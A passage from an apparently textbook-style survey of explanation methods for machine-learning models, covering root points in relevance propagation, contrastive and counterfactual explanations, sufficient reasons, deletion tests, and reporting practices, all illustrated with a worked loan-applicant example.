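Each term of the sum becomes the attribution of one feature. The point r, a reference with a score of 0, is called a *root point*. Ideally it resembles the input but lacks whatever the network detected, like a street photograph with the building blurred out. Finding the nearest root point requires the same search as finding a counterfactual, and Montavon and colleagues note that this search is slow and may not succeed. Their method, *deep Taylor decomposition*, therefore applies the approximation to one neuron at a time, for which a formula gives the root point.

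Take a neuron with inputs (2, 1), weights (1, 1) and an output of max(0, 2 + 1) = 3. A root point is a pair of inputs that add up to 0, and two choices stand out:

- The nearest root is reached by lowering both inputs equally. Lowering each by 1.5 gives (0.5, −0.5), so each input gets a relevance of 1.5.
- With the root at (0, 0), the inputs get 2 and 1.

In general, the nearest root divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to the squares of its weights. Montavon and colleagues recommend this rule when the inputs can take any value. An input from another ReLU unit can't be −0.5, so for such inputs they restrict the root to values of at least 0. The resulting rule divides the relevance in proportion to input times weight and ignores negative weights. For the neuron above, it gives 2 and 1.

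The choice matters more when several neurons contribute. Suppose the score is max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). At the input (2, 1), the first neuron outputs 3 and the second outputs 1, so the score is 4.

| Method | x₁ gets | x₂ gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest root for each neuron | 2 | 2 |
| Positive weights only | 3 | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley, reference (0, 0) | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | 0 |

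Each of the four rows adds up to 4. When x₁ is 2, the score stays at 4 for any x₂ between −2 and 2, so x₂ has no effect near this input. The nearest-root rule still gives x₂ half the credit. Giving it some credit is defensible because x₂ would raise the score if x₁ were 0, which is why Baseline Shapley gives it 0.5.

Montavon and colleagues require that the attributions add up to the score and that none be negative. They concede that these conditions rule out very little. Spreading the score evenly over all the pixels meets them, and so does giving it all to the first pixel. In a test, they trained a network to detect the digits 0 to 3 next to a distracting digit. The plain gradient put considerable relevance on the empty border of the image. A nearest-root search on the whole network lost a large part of the score. The neuron-by-neuron rules preserved the total, which shows that the attributions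 add up but not that each pixel got the right share.

### How free root points can justify anything

In *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, Sixt and Landgraf (2022) consider what happens if the user can choose the root points, and prove a result for each of two cases.

If the root points don't move when the input changes slightly, the whole procedure reduces to the gradient at the input, multiplied by the difference between the input and its root, plus any relevance the root has. With roots at zero, this is gradient times input. The procedure was meant to be more stable than the gradient, so this result removes much of the reason for using it. Others had already noticed special cases. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) rewrites DeepLIFT and one common version of relevance propagation as backpropagation with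 a modified gradient. Both equal gradient times input in a ReLU network with no constant terms and a reference of zero.

If the root points instead move with the input, the user can obtain any explanation. At each step back through the network, the method differentiates the relevance it found in the layer above, and that relevance contains a root point. Suppose a neuron has activation a = 2 and relevance a − r. The table shows three ways to choose the root r.

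| Root r | Relevance at a = 2 | Change in relevance per unit of a |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3a − 5 | 1 | −2 |

All three roots equal 1 here, so nobody could use this neuron's relevance to tell them apart. But the theory does not restrict the last column, which determines what the earlier layer receives.

Sixt and Landgraf also checked the root points that the standard rules imply. For a ReLU network, the approximation is reliable only if the root lies in the same linear piece of the network as the input, which requires at least that the two have the same gradient. For a small network with random weights, they computed the roots for 1,000 inputs. Under one of the rules, only 38.7 per cent of the roots met this minimum requirement. The network was untrained, but it is still a counterexample to any general guarantee that the rule's roots lie in the same linear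 piece as the input.

Sixt and others had earlier found a more practical fault in some rules, which give the same explanation after the last layer's weights are replaced with random numbers. When a rule counts only positive weights, the differences between classes fade as relevance passes back through the layers. Arras and colleagues disputed that this affected their tests, in which a network answers questions about pictures. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the work and found that the heatmaps for a right answer and a wrong one looked alike.

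Defenders of relevance propagation have mostly responded by mixing rules. Kohlbrenner and colleagues use one rule for the last layers of an image network and another for the rest, and their heatmaps do change with the class. In a later guide, Montavon and colleagues advise users to inspect the layers and to ask what kind of explanation people find easiest to understand. Both proposals came before the proof, and neither addresses it. The proof doesn't show that any particular rule gives wrong results, and a user who fixes one rule beforehand gets a definite answer. But the user can no longer cite the theory as a reason to believe that answer, and needs evidence from tests instead.

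### Why this word rather than that?

A program can also contrast two outputs for the same input. This doesn't require a second input, but it assumes that somebody can name the right foil, the output to compare against. That is easy when a lender has two possible decisions and harder when a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, give the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Gradient times input, applied to the score for "barking", usually gives the most credit to the word just before the prediction. That word does matter, since "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing", but it can't explain the choice among such verbs. Yin and Neubig therefore take the gradient of a difference:

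score for "barking" − score for the foil

With "crying" as the foil, the most important word is "dog". With "walking", it is "stop", because people usually stop things they dislike.

Another version of the method erases one word at a time by replacing its numbers with zeros. Suppose erasing "from" lowers the scores for "barking" and "crying" by 6 each. Then "from" gets a credit of 6 − 6 = 0 for the choice of "barking" over "crying". If erasing "dog" lowers the score for "barking" by 3 and the score for "crying" by 0.5, "dog" gets 2.5. Erasure measures an actual change in the output, but it requires running the model once for every word and reintroduces the all-zeros reference.

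To test the methods, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences in which grammar determines the right word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". On GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, the contrastive versions picked out the decisive word better overall than the ordinary ones, which did not always beat random numbers. The advantage tended to be larger when the decisive word was further away. These tests compare an explanation with what should matter according to the rules of grammar. A model might get the grammar right in some other way, and an accurate explanation would then score badly. In a separate study, people predicted the model's choice between two words better with contrastive explanations.

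The difference cancels anything added equally to every score, so it is also unaffected by the manipulation that Srinivas and Fleuret described. It still has the other weaknesses of gradients, such as giving little information where the scores are flat.

### Heatmaps without optimisation

*SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) compares two outputs of an image classifier. To explain why a network labelled a bird a cardinal rather than a summer tanager, it computes three heatmaps from gradients, one for "cardinal", one for "summer tanager" and one for the network's confidence. It inverts the "summer tanager" heatmap by subtracting each value from the largest, then multiplies the three heatmaps together at every location.

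Suppose the red body scores 0.9 for "cardinal" and 0.8 for "summer tanager", while the black mask around the beak scores 0.8 for "cardinal" and 0.1 for "summer tanager". If 0.8 is the highest value in the summer tanager heatmap, the inverted values are 0 for the body and 0.7 for the mask. The body's final score is then 0, however confident the network is there. With a confidence value of 0.9, the mask scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.5. The program then repeats the process on a real photograph of a summer tanager with the two classes swapped, and shows the highlighted regions side by side.

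An earlier method by Goyal and colleagues found such regions by trying every match between the features of the two photographs. On the image network VGG16, it processed 0.02 images per second, compared with 26.5 for the method of Wang and Vasconcelos. On ResNet-50, the speeds were 1.1 and 78.5. Wang and Vasconcelos also used the attributes that the data set lists for each body part, such as colour, to calculate which parts distinguish two species. Their method was usually at least as good as the earlier one at locating these parts. On VGG16, its precision was 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the earlier method, when the foil was a random species, and 0.64 compared with 0.56 when the foil was a similar species.

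Wang and Vasconcelos also used the heatmaps to teach people to distinguish two species of warbler, which none of them could do beforehand. After ten pairs of photographs, learners who saw the heatmaps averaged 95 per cent accuracy, compared with 77 per cent for those who saw the whole image highlighted and 60 per cent for those who saw random regions highlighted.

These results show that the highlighted regions help people tell birds apart. They are weaker evidence about the network, because the program never changes the cardinal's mask to see whether the label changes. Multiplying the heatmaps assumes that a region with high credit for one class and low credit for the other determines the network's choice between them. Goyal's slower search does test its replacements on the network.

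### Retrieving a real case

The photograph of the summer tanager is a retrieved case, an existing input that got the other result. Wang and Vasconcelos report a finding by Goyal and colleagues that almost any photograph of the other species works about equally well. This makes sense for birds, since members of a species share its defining features. Approved loan applicants have much less in common, so a lender would look for the one most like the person it refused.

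Suppose the lender's files contain three approved applicants. The first earns 56 and owes 7, the second earns 70 and owes 10, and the third earns 80 and owes 15. Their Euclidean distances from our applicant are 6.7, 20 and 30.4, so the program returns the first. The closest counterfactual, an income of 52 with a debt of 6, is 4.5 away. Retrieval can never find anything closer than the closest counterfactual, and usually returns something further away.

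In exchange, the lender gets a real person and a much easier search. The program compares the applicant with each stored case once, which takes time proportional to the number of cases, whatever the shape of the network. If it considers only people whom the current model approves, every result is valid without further checks, except when the model scores each case by its neighbours, like the outlier detector that Amico and colleagues studied. Choosing people by the outcomes recorded in the files would be a mistake, because an older model or a member of staff may have approved someone whom the current model would refuse.

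Retrieval works well only if the files contain somebody similar. A person with an unusual combination of income and debt may be compared with someone who differs in every feature. The lender also has to avoid revealing one customer's finances to another.

### Generators that answer in one pass

A lender that explains thousands of decisions a day could train a second network, called a *generator*, to produce the counterfactuals. During training, the generator receives many applications and outputs a changed version of each. The training loss penalises versions that miss the desired score or differ too much from the original, much like the objective that Wachter and colleagues minimise for one applicant at a time. After training, the generator turns any new application into a counterfactual in a single pass.

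The search now happens during training, and the method assumes, without any guarantee, that what the generator learned there also holds for new applicants. For the lender's formula and Euclidean distance, a perfect generator would give our applicant an income of 52 and a debt of 6. If it returned 51.9 and 6 instead, her score would be −0.1 and the lender would refuse her. The lender therefore has to run its own model on every proposal and search for a counterfactual whenever a proposal fails.

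Some of a generator's failures are unavoidable. Suppose a model refuses everyone whose single feature x lies strictly between −1 and 1. The closest counterfactual is 1 for someone at 0.5 and −1 for someone at −0.5. A network built from the usual components changes its output continuously as x changes. If it gets those two people right, its output must pass through every value between −1 and 1 for the people in between, and the model refuses all of those values. The generator can avoid this by sending everyone to 1, but then the counterfactual is no longer the closest for half of them. The difficulty comes from the jump in the closest counterfactual from −1 to 1, which Fokkema and colleagues also found. A search handles the jump easily because it treats each person separately.

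For loan applications, the gain in speed may not be worth the effort, because the search by Pal and colleagues usually took a fraction of a second and most applicants can wait that long. A generator makes more sense for images and other large inputs, where each step of a search takes a lot of computation.

### Values that settle the decision

A *sufficient reason* is a set of feature values that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, and that would no longer do so if any value were left out. It shows which values were already enough for the decision, rather than the changes that would have altered it, which a counterfactual shows.

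For our applicant, neither value alone is a sufficient reason for the decision. With an income of 50 and no debt she would score 10, and with an income of 60 and a debt of 10 she would score 0. Her only sufficient reason is her whole application, which tells her very little. The explanation is more useful for an applicant who earns 30. Her income alone is a sufficient reason, because she would score −10 even with no debt.

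That answer depends on the rule that debt can't be negative. A program needs a range for every feature to check a decision "whatever the other features are", so the explanation depends on the choice of ranges instead of the choice of a reference. If the ranges are too wide, they include impossible applications, which can prevent a set of values from counting as sufficient.

*Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) surveys ways to make these explanations more general. An explanation can give intervals instead of exact values. For example, an income of at most 50 together with a debt of at least 10 always leads to a refusal, which covers our applicant and everyone worse off. An explanation can also give a condition that combines features. In one of the paper's examples, a small network assigns a class to the input (1, 1, 3), where each feature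 ranges from 0 to 4. The values x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 3 are a sufficient reason for that class. The intervals x₁ ≥ 1 and x₃ ≥ 3 are also sufficient, as is the much broader condition x₁ + x₃ ≥ 4. For the lender, the broadest condition that guarantees refusal is income − 2 × debt < 40, which is the lender's own rule. As an explanation becomes more general, it gets closer to a description of the whole model and harder to read.

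Sufficient reasons are linked to counterfactuals because a set of values is enough for the decision exactly when every counterfactual changes at least one of them. The values aren't enough exactly when some input keeps them all but gets another decision, and such an input is a counterfactual that changes none of them.

This makes it easy to count the sufficient reasons for refusing the applicant who answered no to 20 questions and needed five yeses. If 16 of her noes are fixed, at most four answers can become yes, so the lender must refuse her. If only 15 are fixed, the other five could all become yes. Every set of 16 noes is therefore a sufficient reason, which gives 4,845 of them (20 × 19 × 18 × 17, divided by 24). She had 15,504 closest counterfactuals, so dropping the reference reduces the number of competing explanations, but thousands remain. It also limits how much the lender can conceal.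 A lender that wants to avoid mentioning one question can choose from 969 sufficient reasons, but whichever it gives, it must disclose 16 of the other 19 questions.

Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2024), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, prove an upper limit on the number of sufficient reasons. When each feature has two possible values, a decision can have at most as many sufficient reasons as there are ways to pick half of the features. For 20 questions the limit is 184,756, which the lender would reach by requiring 11 yeses instead of five.

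### The cost of a guarantee

To find a sufficient reason, a program can encode the network for a solver, which checks whether any input keeps certain values, stays within the ranges and gets a different decision. The program starts with all the values fixed and releases them one at a time. If the solver proves that no other decision is possible, the value stays released; otherwise the program fixes it again. For the 20 questions, this releases the first four and keeps the other 16 fixed, so the order of the questions determines which of the 4,845 reasons the applicant sees.

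The procedure queries the solver only once per feature, but each query can be as hard as the exact search for a counterfactual. Finding the reason with the *fewest* values is harder still. Barceló and colleagues proved that this is NP-complete even for decision trees, where a single pass finds the fewest changes that would reverse a decision.

Kolárik and colleagues describe a tool that takes the solver's proof that an input can't get another decision and extracts from it a broader condition that still guarantees the decision. But this condition may be a list of limits on weighted sums of features, which few applicants could use.

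Guarantees over all possible inputs are also too demanding for most images. If thousands of pixels are free to vary, an adversarial change to them can often alter the label, so the explanation might have to include nearly the whole image. One response is to guarantee the decision only for inputs within a small distance of the original. Chockler and colleagues instead call a set of pixels sufficient if the network still gives the same label when a single masking colour covers all the others, which reintroduces a reference. They cite earlier evidence that the colour hardly affects the results, but the label might change with a different background.

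Even with this weaker definition, finding a second explanation is as hard in the worst case as finding the first, so their program uses an approximate search. For 96 per cent of a set of everyday photographs, it found several explanations that shared no pixels. In one photograph that a network had labelled "tennis racket", either part of the racket or the player's shorts was enough to produce the label. A search that stopped at the racket would not have revealed the error with the shorts.

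Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, replace the guarantee with a probability. They measure how often the decision stays the same when the other features come from a chosen population. If 80 per cent of all applicants earn less than 60, a debt of 10 is sufficient for refusal with a probability of 0.8. Among people who earn more than 60, the probability is 0. Watson and colleagues prove that when a model's output is simply yes or no, the quantity v(S) in a Shapley value is a probability of this kind. A user who relaxes the guarantee therefore still has to choose a reference distribution.

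### Models with an answer by formula

For some models, no search is necessary because a formula gives the exact answer. If the score adds up features with weights w₁ to wₙ, the closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance for a target score t is

x′ = x + (t − f(x)) × w / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

For our applicant, t − f(x) is 10, the weights are 1 and −2, and their squares add up to 5. The formula adds 10/5 × (1, −2) to her application, which gives an income of 52 and a debt of 6. If she can't change her income, the lender leaves it out of the calculation and her debt has to fall by 5.

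Sufficient reasons are nearly as easy to find for such a model when the features are yes-or-no answers. The program calculates how much changing each answer could raise the score. Starting with the smallest increases, it leaves answers free to vary as long as their total increase stays below the shortfall, and it fixes the rest.

The closest counterfactual can also have a formula when the boundary is curved. For the model that refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1, it is the applicant's position divided by its distance from the centre. Someone at (0.3, 0.4) is 0.5 from the centre, so their closest counterfactual is (0.6, 0.8). The formula fails only at the centre, where the distance is zero.

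All these cases assume that the simple model decides well enough for the lender to use it. If the lender decides with a neural network and uses a linear formula only to explain the results, the answers are exact for the formula but may be wrong for the network. A simple model can also give more than one explanation, as in the case of the lender that only counts yeses.

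## Checking and reporting how far an explanation depends on its reference

An attribution always requires a choice of reference, and a search for the closest counterfactual always requires a choice of distance measure. Whoever produces the explanation can find out how much the choice matters and report it, usually by running the method and the model a few more times.

### Checking an attribution

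For an attribution, the check has five steps:

1. State the question, including the foil.
2. Print the reference and its score.
3. Check completeness.
4. Repeat the calculation with other references that suit the question.
5. Report any feature whose sign or rank changes.

Our applicant asks why the lender refused her rather than approving her, so the reference should be an application that the lender approves. This rules out the common default of all zeros, which scores −40 and would be refused. Suppose the lender instead uses the typical approved applicant, who earns 80, owes 15 and scores 10. Compared with this reference, our applicant's income contributes −30 and her debt contributes +10. The total, −20, equals her score minus the reference's score, so the arithmetic is right.

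For step 4, the lender can use the average applicant, the colleague and the debt-free applicant, who also score 10. Across the four comparisons, the attribution to income ranges from −30 to 0 and the attribution to debt from −20 to +10. Income's is larger in two comparisons, debt's is larger in one, and they tie in the other. The lender should fix the list of references before it sees any results. Otherwise, it could drop a comparison whose result it doesn't like.

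Because the sign changes with the reference, the applicant can't read "debt: +10" as advice. To find out what paying off debt would do, the lender can lower the debt, keep the income the same and run the model again. The only reference this test needs is her own application.

### Checking a counterfactual

A counterfactual needs different checks. The lender runs the model on it to confirm that the decision changes, measures how far it is from real approved applicants, repeats the search from other starting points, and tests the counterfactual on a retrained model.

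An income of 60 with a debt of 10 passes the first check with a score of exactly 0, so the lender would refuse her if her income came to 59.9. Suppose the lender therefore aims for a score of 3. Because its formula is linear, every starting point leads to the same closest counterfactual, so the lender varies the distance measure instead and gets three candidates. The table compares them by Euclidean distance. The approved applicants in the lender's files earn 56, 70 and 80. The last column uses the replacement formula from earlier, 2 × income − debt − 100.

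| Income and debt | Distance from her application | Features changed | Distance from nearest approved applicant | Score with the new formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 and 10 | 13.0 | 1 | 7.0 | 16 |
| 50 and 3.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 6.9 | −3.5 |
| 52.6 and 4.8 | 5.8 | 2 | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Paying off debt is the only change in the table that stops working under the new formula, which would refuse her even after she had paid it off. A lender that skipped the last check might still recommend it, because under the present formula it looks at least as good as earning more on every measure.

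If the model is a neural network, the lender can retrain it several times with different random seeds and report how many versions approve the counterfactual. Trying other starting points for the search also matters more with a neural network. On the network that approved a narrow band of incomes around 44, a single search could have returned a higher income, a lower one or nothing.

### The report for the applicant

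The lender's report could read as follows:

> We refused your application because your score was −10 and approval requires at least 0. To explain why you scored lower than applicants we approve, we compared you with a typical one, who earns 80,000, owes 15,000 and scores 10. Your lower income put you 30 points behind this person, and your lower debt put you 10 points ahead. When we also compared you with three other applicants who scored 10, the effect of your income ranged from −30 to 0, and the effect of your debt from −20 to +10. The +10 comes from owing less than the person in the comparison. Debt still lowers your score, and every 1,000 you pay off adds 2 points. With your present debt, an income of 63,000 would be enough for approval, and you would still qualify with an income as low as 62,000 and a debt as high as 11,000. With your present income, a debt of 3,500 would also be enough.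 In case our formula changes, we tested both suggestions on another formula, under which the higher income would be enough but the lower debt would not.

This is much longer than "income −30, debt +10", mostly because it states which conclusions she can't draw. It leaves out the third candidate because that one passes the new formula by only 0.4 points. It also leaves out things she might want to know, such as whether the lender would have treated a man differently.

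### Deletion and insertion tests

Some researchers hope to find the right reference by testing which attributions best match the model. A *deletion test* replaces the features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and adds up the model's scores after each replacement. A lower total is better because it means the score depended heavily on the highest-ranked features. An *insertion test* starts with every feature replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first, so a higher total is better.

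Both tests have to replace the features with something, and that replacement is itself a reference. The table shows a deletion test on our applicant, repeated with four different replacements.

| Replacement | Total if income goes first | Total if debt goes first | Better ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −100 | −30 | Income first |
| Average applicant | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Typical approved applicant | 30 | −10 | Debt first |
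| Her own values plus random noise from 0 to 1 (average result) | −20 | −21.5 | Debt first |

With zeros, for example, replacing her income first gives −60 and then −40, a total of −100. For a formula that adds up weighted features, replacing a feature lowers the score by its weight times the difference between its value and the replacement. This is the attribution the feature gets when the replacement is the reference. The test therefore favours attributions that use the same reference as it does, so it can't be used to choose a reference.

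Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same problem in ResNet50, an image network. They ran the deletion test with more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. They varied how deleted pixels were replaced by adding noise, using a single value such as zero or the mean, averaging or shuffling nearby pixels, or keeping only some of the image's frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much that a researcher could favour one by choosing a suitable replacement.

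Insertion rankings were more stable on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues don't take this as a reason to trust them. The insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and about 80 per cent of the score came from images unlike those the network had trained on. The test may mainly reward methods that quickly restore something familiar to the network. The deletion score came mostly from more ordinary images. On a vision transformer, a different kind of network, even the insertion rankings were slightly unstable. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this didn't stabilise the rankings either.

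They also prove that the problem arises in linear models. When features are replaced with zeros, the best ranking orders them by weight times input. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a reference of zero both give this ranking. When noise is added instead, the best ranking depends only on the weights.

The paper concludes that ranking features from highest weight to lowest is best with noise, but this order seems to be backwards. Noise between 0 and 1 raises a feature by 0.5 on average, so it raises the score most where the weight is highest. To keep the total low, the test has to start with the lowest weight, which is why debt comes first in the last row of the table. The main point still holds, because the best ranking changes with the replacement.

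### Removing information without making strange images

Picard and colleagues argue that a good replacement should remove the information in the pixels without making the image unlike the training images. They measured removal by how far the network's class scores fell, and unlikeness by the distance between the network's internal activations on the altered image and on the nearest training image. Among existing replacements, those that removed more information also produced images less like the training images. The network often predicted some class confidently even when the image consisted entirely of replacement values.

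Using a generative model to fill the gap realistically can also restore the evidence that the test removed. Suppose a network recognises a husky by the snow behind it. A correct attribution ranks the snow highest, so a deletion test removes it first, but a generative model given the rest of the photograph will probably put the snow back. The class score then hardly falls, and the correct attribution scores poorly on the test.

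One proposal is to make a separate replacement image for each network. A program fixes the strength of each spatial frequency, from coarse patterns to fine ones, at its average in the data. It then shifts the patterns until the activations just before the network's last layer are as close to zero as possible. The last layer then receives almost no input, so its output comes mainly from its constant terms.

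By their measures, this image is a better compromise than the existing replacements. But they designed it to bring the activations close to zero, and both measures depend on those activations, so this is weak evidence that it gives fairer tests. The search may also miss the best image, because it can stop at a local optimum. Even a perfect version would be a reference for one particular question, which is which pixels give this network any evidence at all. A doctor who wants to know how a scan differs from a healthy one would need a different reference.

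Retraining can reduce the problem of testing a model on images unlike its training data. Sarpong and Commey describe a test that removes the highest-ranked features from all the data, trains a new model and measures how much accuracy falls. The new model is trained on altered images, so the test images resemble its training data. This takes a lot of computation, though, and the new model may rely on features that the original did not use.

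Researchers can also test attribution methods on models whose workings they already know. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks by hand to do this. In one network, a value of zero carries information, as a heart rate of 0 would, and they expect a good method to give that feature some credit. Such tests can catch software errors, and theirs revealed a discrepancy in a popular library. But someone still has to decide what the correct attribution is, and deciding that a heart rate of 0 deserves credit already rules out zero as the reference.

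### What an attribution can't reveal about nearby inputs

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive attribution can be no better than guessing for predicting whether raising the feature would raise the score, although people often read it that way. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and *linear*. A method is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular family of Shapley methods, have both properties.

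The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must be able to take a range of values around the input, and at least some of the references must lie outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the possible models must be varied enough that knowing how a model behaves near the input doesn't reveal how it behaves further away. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition.

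Suppose two networks use only income, and their scores change linearly between the values in this table.

| Income | 45 | 50 | 55 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | −15 | −10 | −5 | 10 |
| Network B | −5 | −10 | −15 | 10 |

With a reference of 80, completeness gives income an attribution of −20 in both networks. Yet if an applicant who earns 50 got a raise of 5, their score would rise by 5 points in network A and fall by 5 points in network B. If both networks instead gave a score of −30 at an income of 80, both attributions would become +20, even though the scores near 50 would be the same as before.

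Suppose a user sees only the attribution and has to decide whether the model's score rises or falls near the input. The user has a lowest chance of being correct across all models whose score rises, and another across all models whose score falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in general, these two chances can't add up to more than 1, which is what a coin toss achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model responds to a feature at all.

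The theorem doesn't apply if the user knows that the model is linear, because the attribution then reveals a feature's weight whenever the feature's value differs from the reference. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, which isn't complete. For a small enough change in a feature, the gradient can always distinguish a model that responds clearly from one that barely responds.

This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. In one calculation the score is f(x) = axⁿ − x, where a varies randomly around 0, and they state that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of the models. If n = 2 and the references have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75, the attribution is a/4 − 1 and the gradient is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31 per cent of the time if a follows a standard normal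 distribution. But the result seems to need a condition on the mean of the references, because the signs differ less than 1 per cent of the time if every reference is 0.95.

The experiments used trained networks and eight standard data sets. When used to tell whether to raise or lower a feature, or whether the network responded to it, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than random guessing. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to random guessing.

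The researchers found the correct answers by making 20 copies of each input, varying one feature across a range around its original value, and running the model on every copy. A user can do the same. For example, a hospital can check whether a network uses a watermark on an X-ray by changing the watermark and seeing whether the result changes. The test covers only the values tried, and testing combinations of features takes many more runs, but it directly measures what the user wants to know. The attribution can still correctly explain why the input and the reference scored differently.

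### A checklist for attributions

Sarpong and Commey propose that studies report ten things about their attributions:

- the model and the exact output they explain;
- what counts as a feature, and any processing before display;
- the reference or reference distribution;
- how the method fills in missing features;
- the path or sampling method;
- which mathematical properties hold and which don't;
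- the size of any approximation, with random seeds and uncertainty;
- whether the attributions change when someone randomises the model's weights or its training labels;
- at least one measure of how well the attributions match the model, and one of their stability;
- known weaknesses that apply to the case.

Sarpong and Commey illustrate their checklist with a credit model that has 14 features. In their sample report, they name 1,000 training cases as the reference distribution and warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio are correlated. They don't give the model's average score for those cases or any results from a second reference population, and the checklist requires neither. The checklist also accepts deletion and insertion tests as evidence, although they acknowledge that these tests depend on the values used to replace features.

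In their view, dependence on the reference is a failure only if a researcher leaves the reference unstated or claims that the result is the only correct one. That standard is reasonable when the readers are other researchers, who can rerun the method with a different reference. A loan applicant usually can't, so she needs the lender to do it for her.

### Explanation cards

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that explanation providers should add a plain-language card stating what an explanation does and doesn't imply. In their example, a bank rejects a 32-year-old's application and tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that being two years older won't matter and that saving more than the target won't hurt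 her chances. She may also assume that the bank gives similar people the same advice. For a complicated model, all three assumptions can be false.

Their sample card for a real credit data set tells an applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that saving more is fine, that the advice holds only if she doesn't open a checking account, and that changing jobs may affect the decision. It also describes which similar applicants would get the same advice.

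Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual *stable* if the model approves everything within some range around it. They call the counterfactual *stable around the input* if the same change would also work for everyone within some range of the applicant. They prove that a counterfactual with neither property gives no reliable information about how the model behaves. An income of 60 with a debt of 10 has neither property, because it lies exactly on the lender's boundary. An income of 63 is stable, and the lender's report gives the size of the range, which matters because even a tiny range meets the definition.

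They also designed a card for doctors who use SHAP with a model of heart disease. In one example, the attribution for age seems to rise with age among similar patients, which suggests that the model predicts higher risk for patients because they are older. But when the researchers changed only one patient's age, the predicted risk fell. The card therefore shows how the prediction for each of about 50 similar patients changes when the program varies that patient's age. If the results vary widely, the doctor shouldn't use the attributions to predict the effect of age. This is a direct test like the one by Bilodeau and colleagues, but it doesn't show what would happen with a different reference population.

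Günther and colleagues argue that the cards could also help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to a clear and meaningful explanation. The Act doesn't require a card, and a lender would still need to check that its card met the legal standard.

### Measures for counterfactuals

*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) reviews the usual measures for counterfactuals. These include validity, closeness to the input, the number of changed features, plausibility, whether the person can make the changes, and whether the counterfactual lies among cases that mostly get the desired result. Stefanowski finds no clear guidelines for using any of them except validity. Many of the measures conflict, and no method is best on all of them. Researchers tend to design a method for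 particular measures and then show that it does well on those.

He and two colleagues suggest running several methods and discarding any counterfactual if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. If several remain, the program picks the one closest to an imaginary ideal with the best value on each measure.

This rule makes the comparison systematic, but the result depends on the measures someone chooses. If the lender scores its three candidates with only the present formula, the rule discards the higher income because paying off debt beats it. The rule keeps the higher income if the lender also counts the score with the new formula. If the lender measures distance by dividing changes in income by 20 and changes in debt by 4, as it did earlier, the higher income beats both alternatives. It does better on every measure except the number of changed features,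 where it ties with the lower debt.

Stefanowski also warns that explanations can become outdated as data and models change, while most measures assume that both stay fixed. In other work, he and a colleague took groups of similar people and measured the angle between the changes recommended to each group before and after such a shift. When the lender adopts the new formula, the shortest route to approval changes direction from (1, −2) to (2, −1). The cosine of the angle between these directions is 0.8, and it would be 1 if they were the same. A lender could monitor this number and warn applicants when its earlier advice no longer holds.

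### Evidence from users

These works provide little evidence that more detailed reporting helps people. Neither the checklist nor the explanation cards came with a user study, and Günther and colleagues leave that test to future work. They cite a study by VanNostrand and colleagues in which people found counterfactuals easier to understand when they covered a region of values. This gives some support to the range in the lender's report, but not to the list of comparisons.

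Researchers often skip such tests. Stefanowski cites a survey in which 97 per cent of the papers claimed that explanations serve users, but most had not tested this claim with users. In another survey, which covered 381 papers, only 5 per cent explicitly focused on evaluating the methods in depth.

He also describes a study in which 148 people chose the best explanations for photographs of animals. They preferred one method overall, and often chose explanations that matched their expectations about which body parts mattered, such as a tiger's stripes. The study therefore measured which explanations looked right to people, but an accurate explanation can look wrong. For example, people might reject a correct heatmap showing that a network recognised a tennis racket by the player's shorts.

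A more useful test would measure what people conclude from an explanation. Researchers could give one group the lender's full report and another only "income −30, debt +10", then ask both groups whether paying off debt would help.
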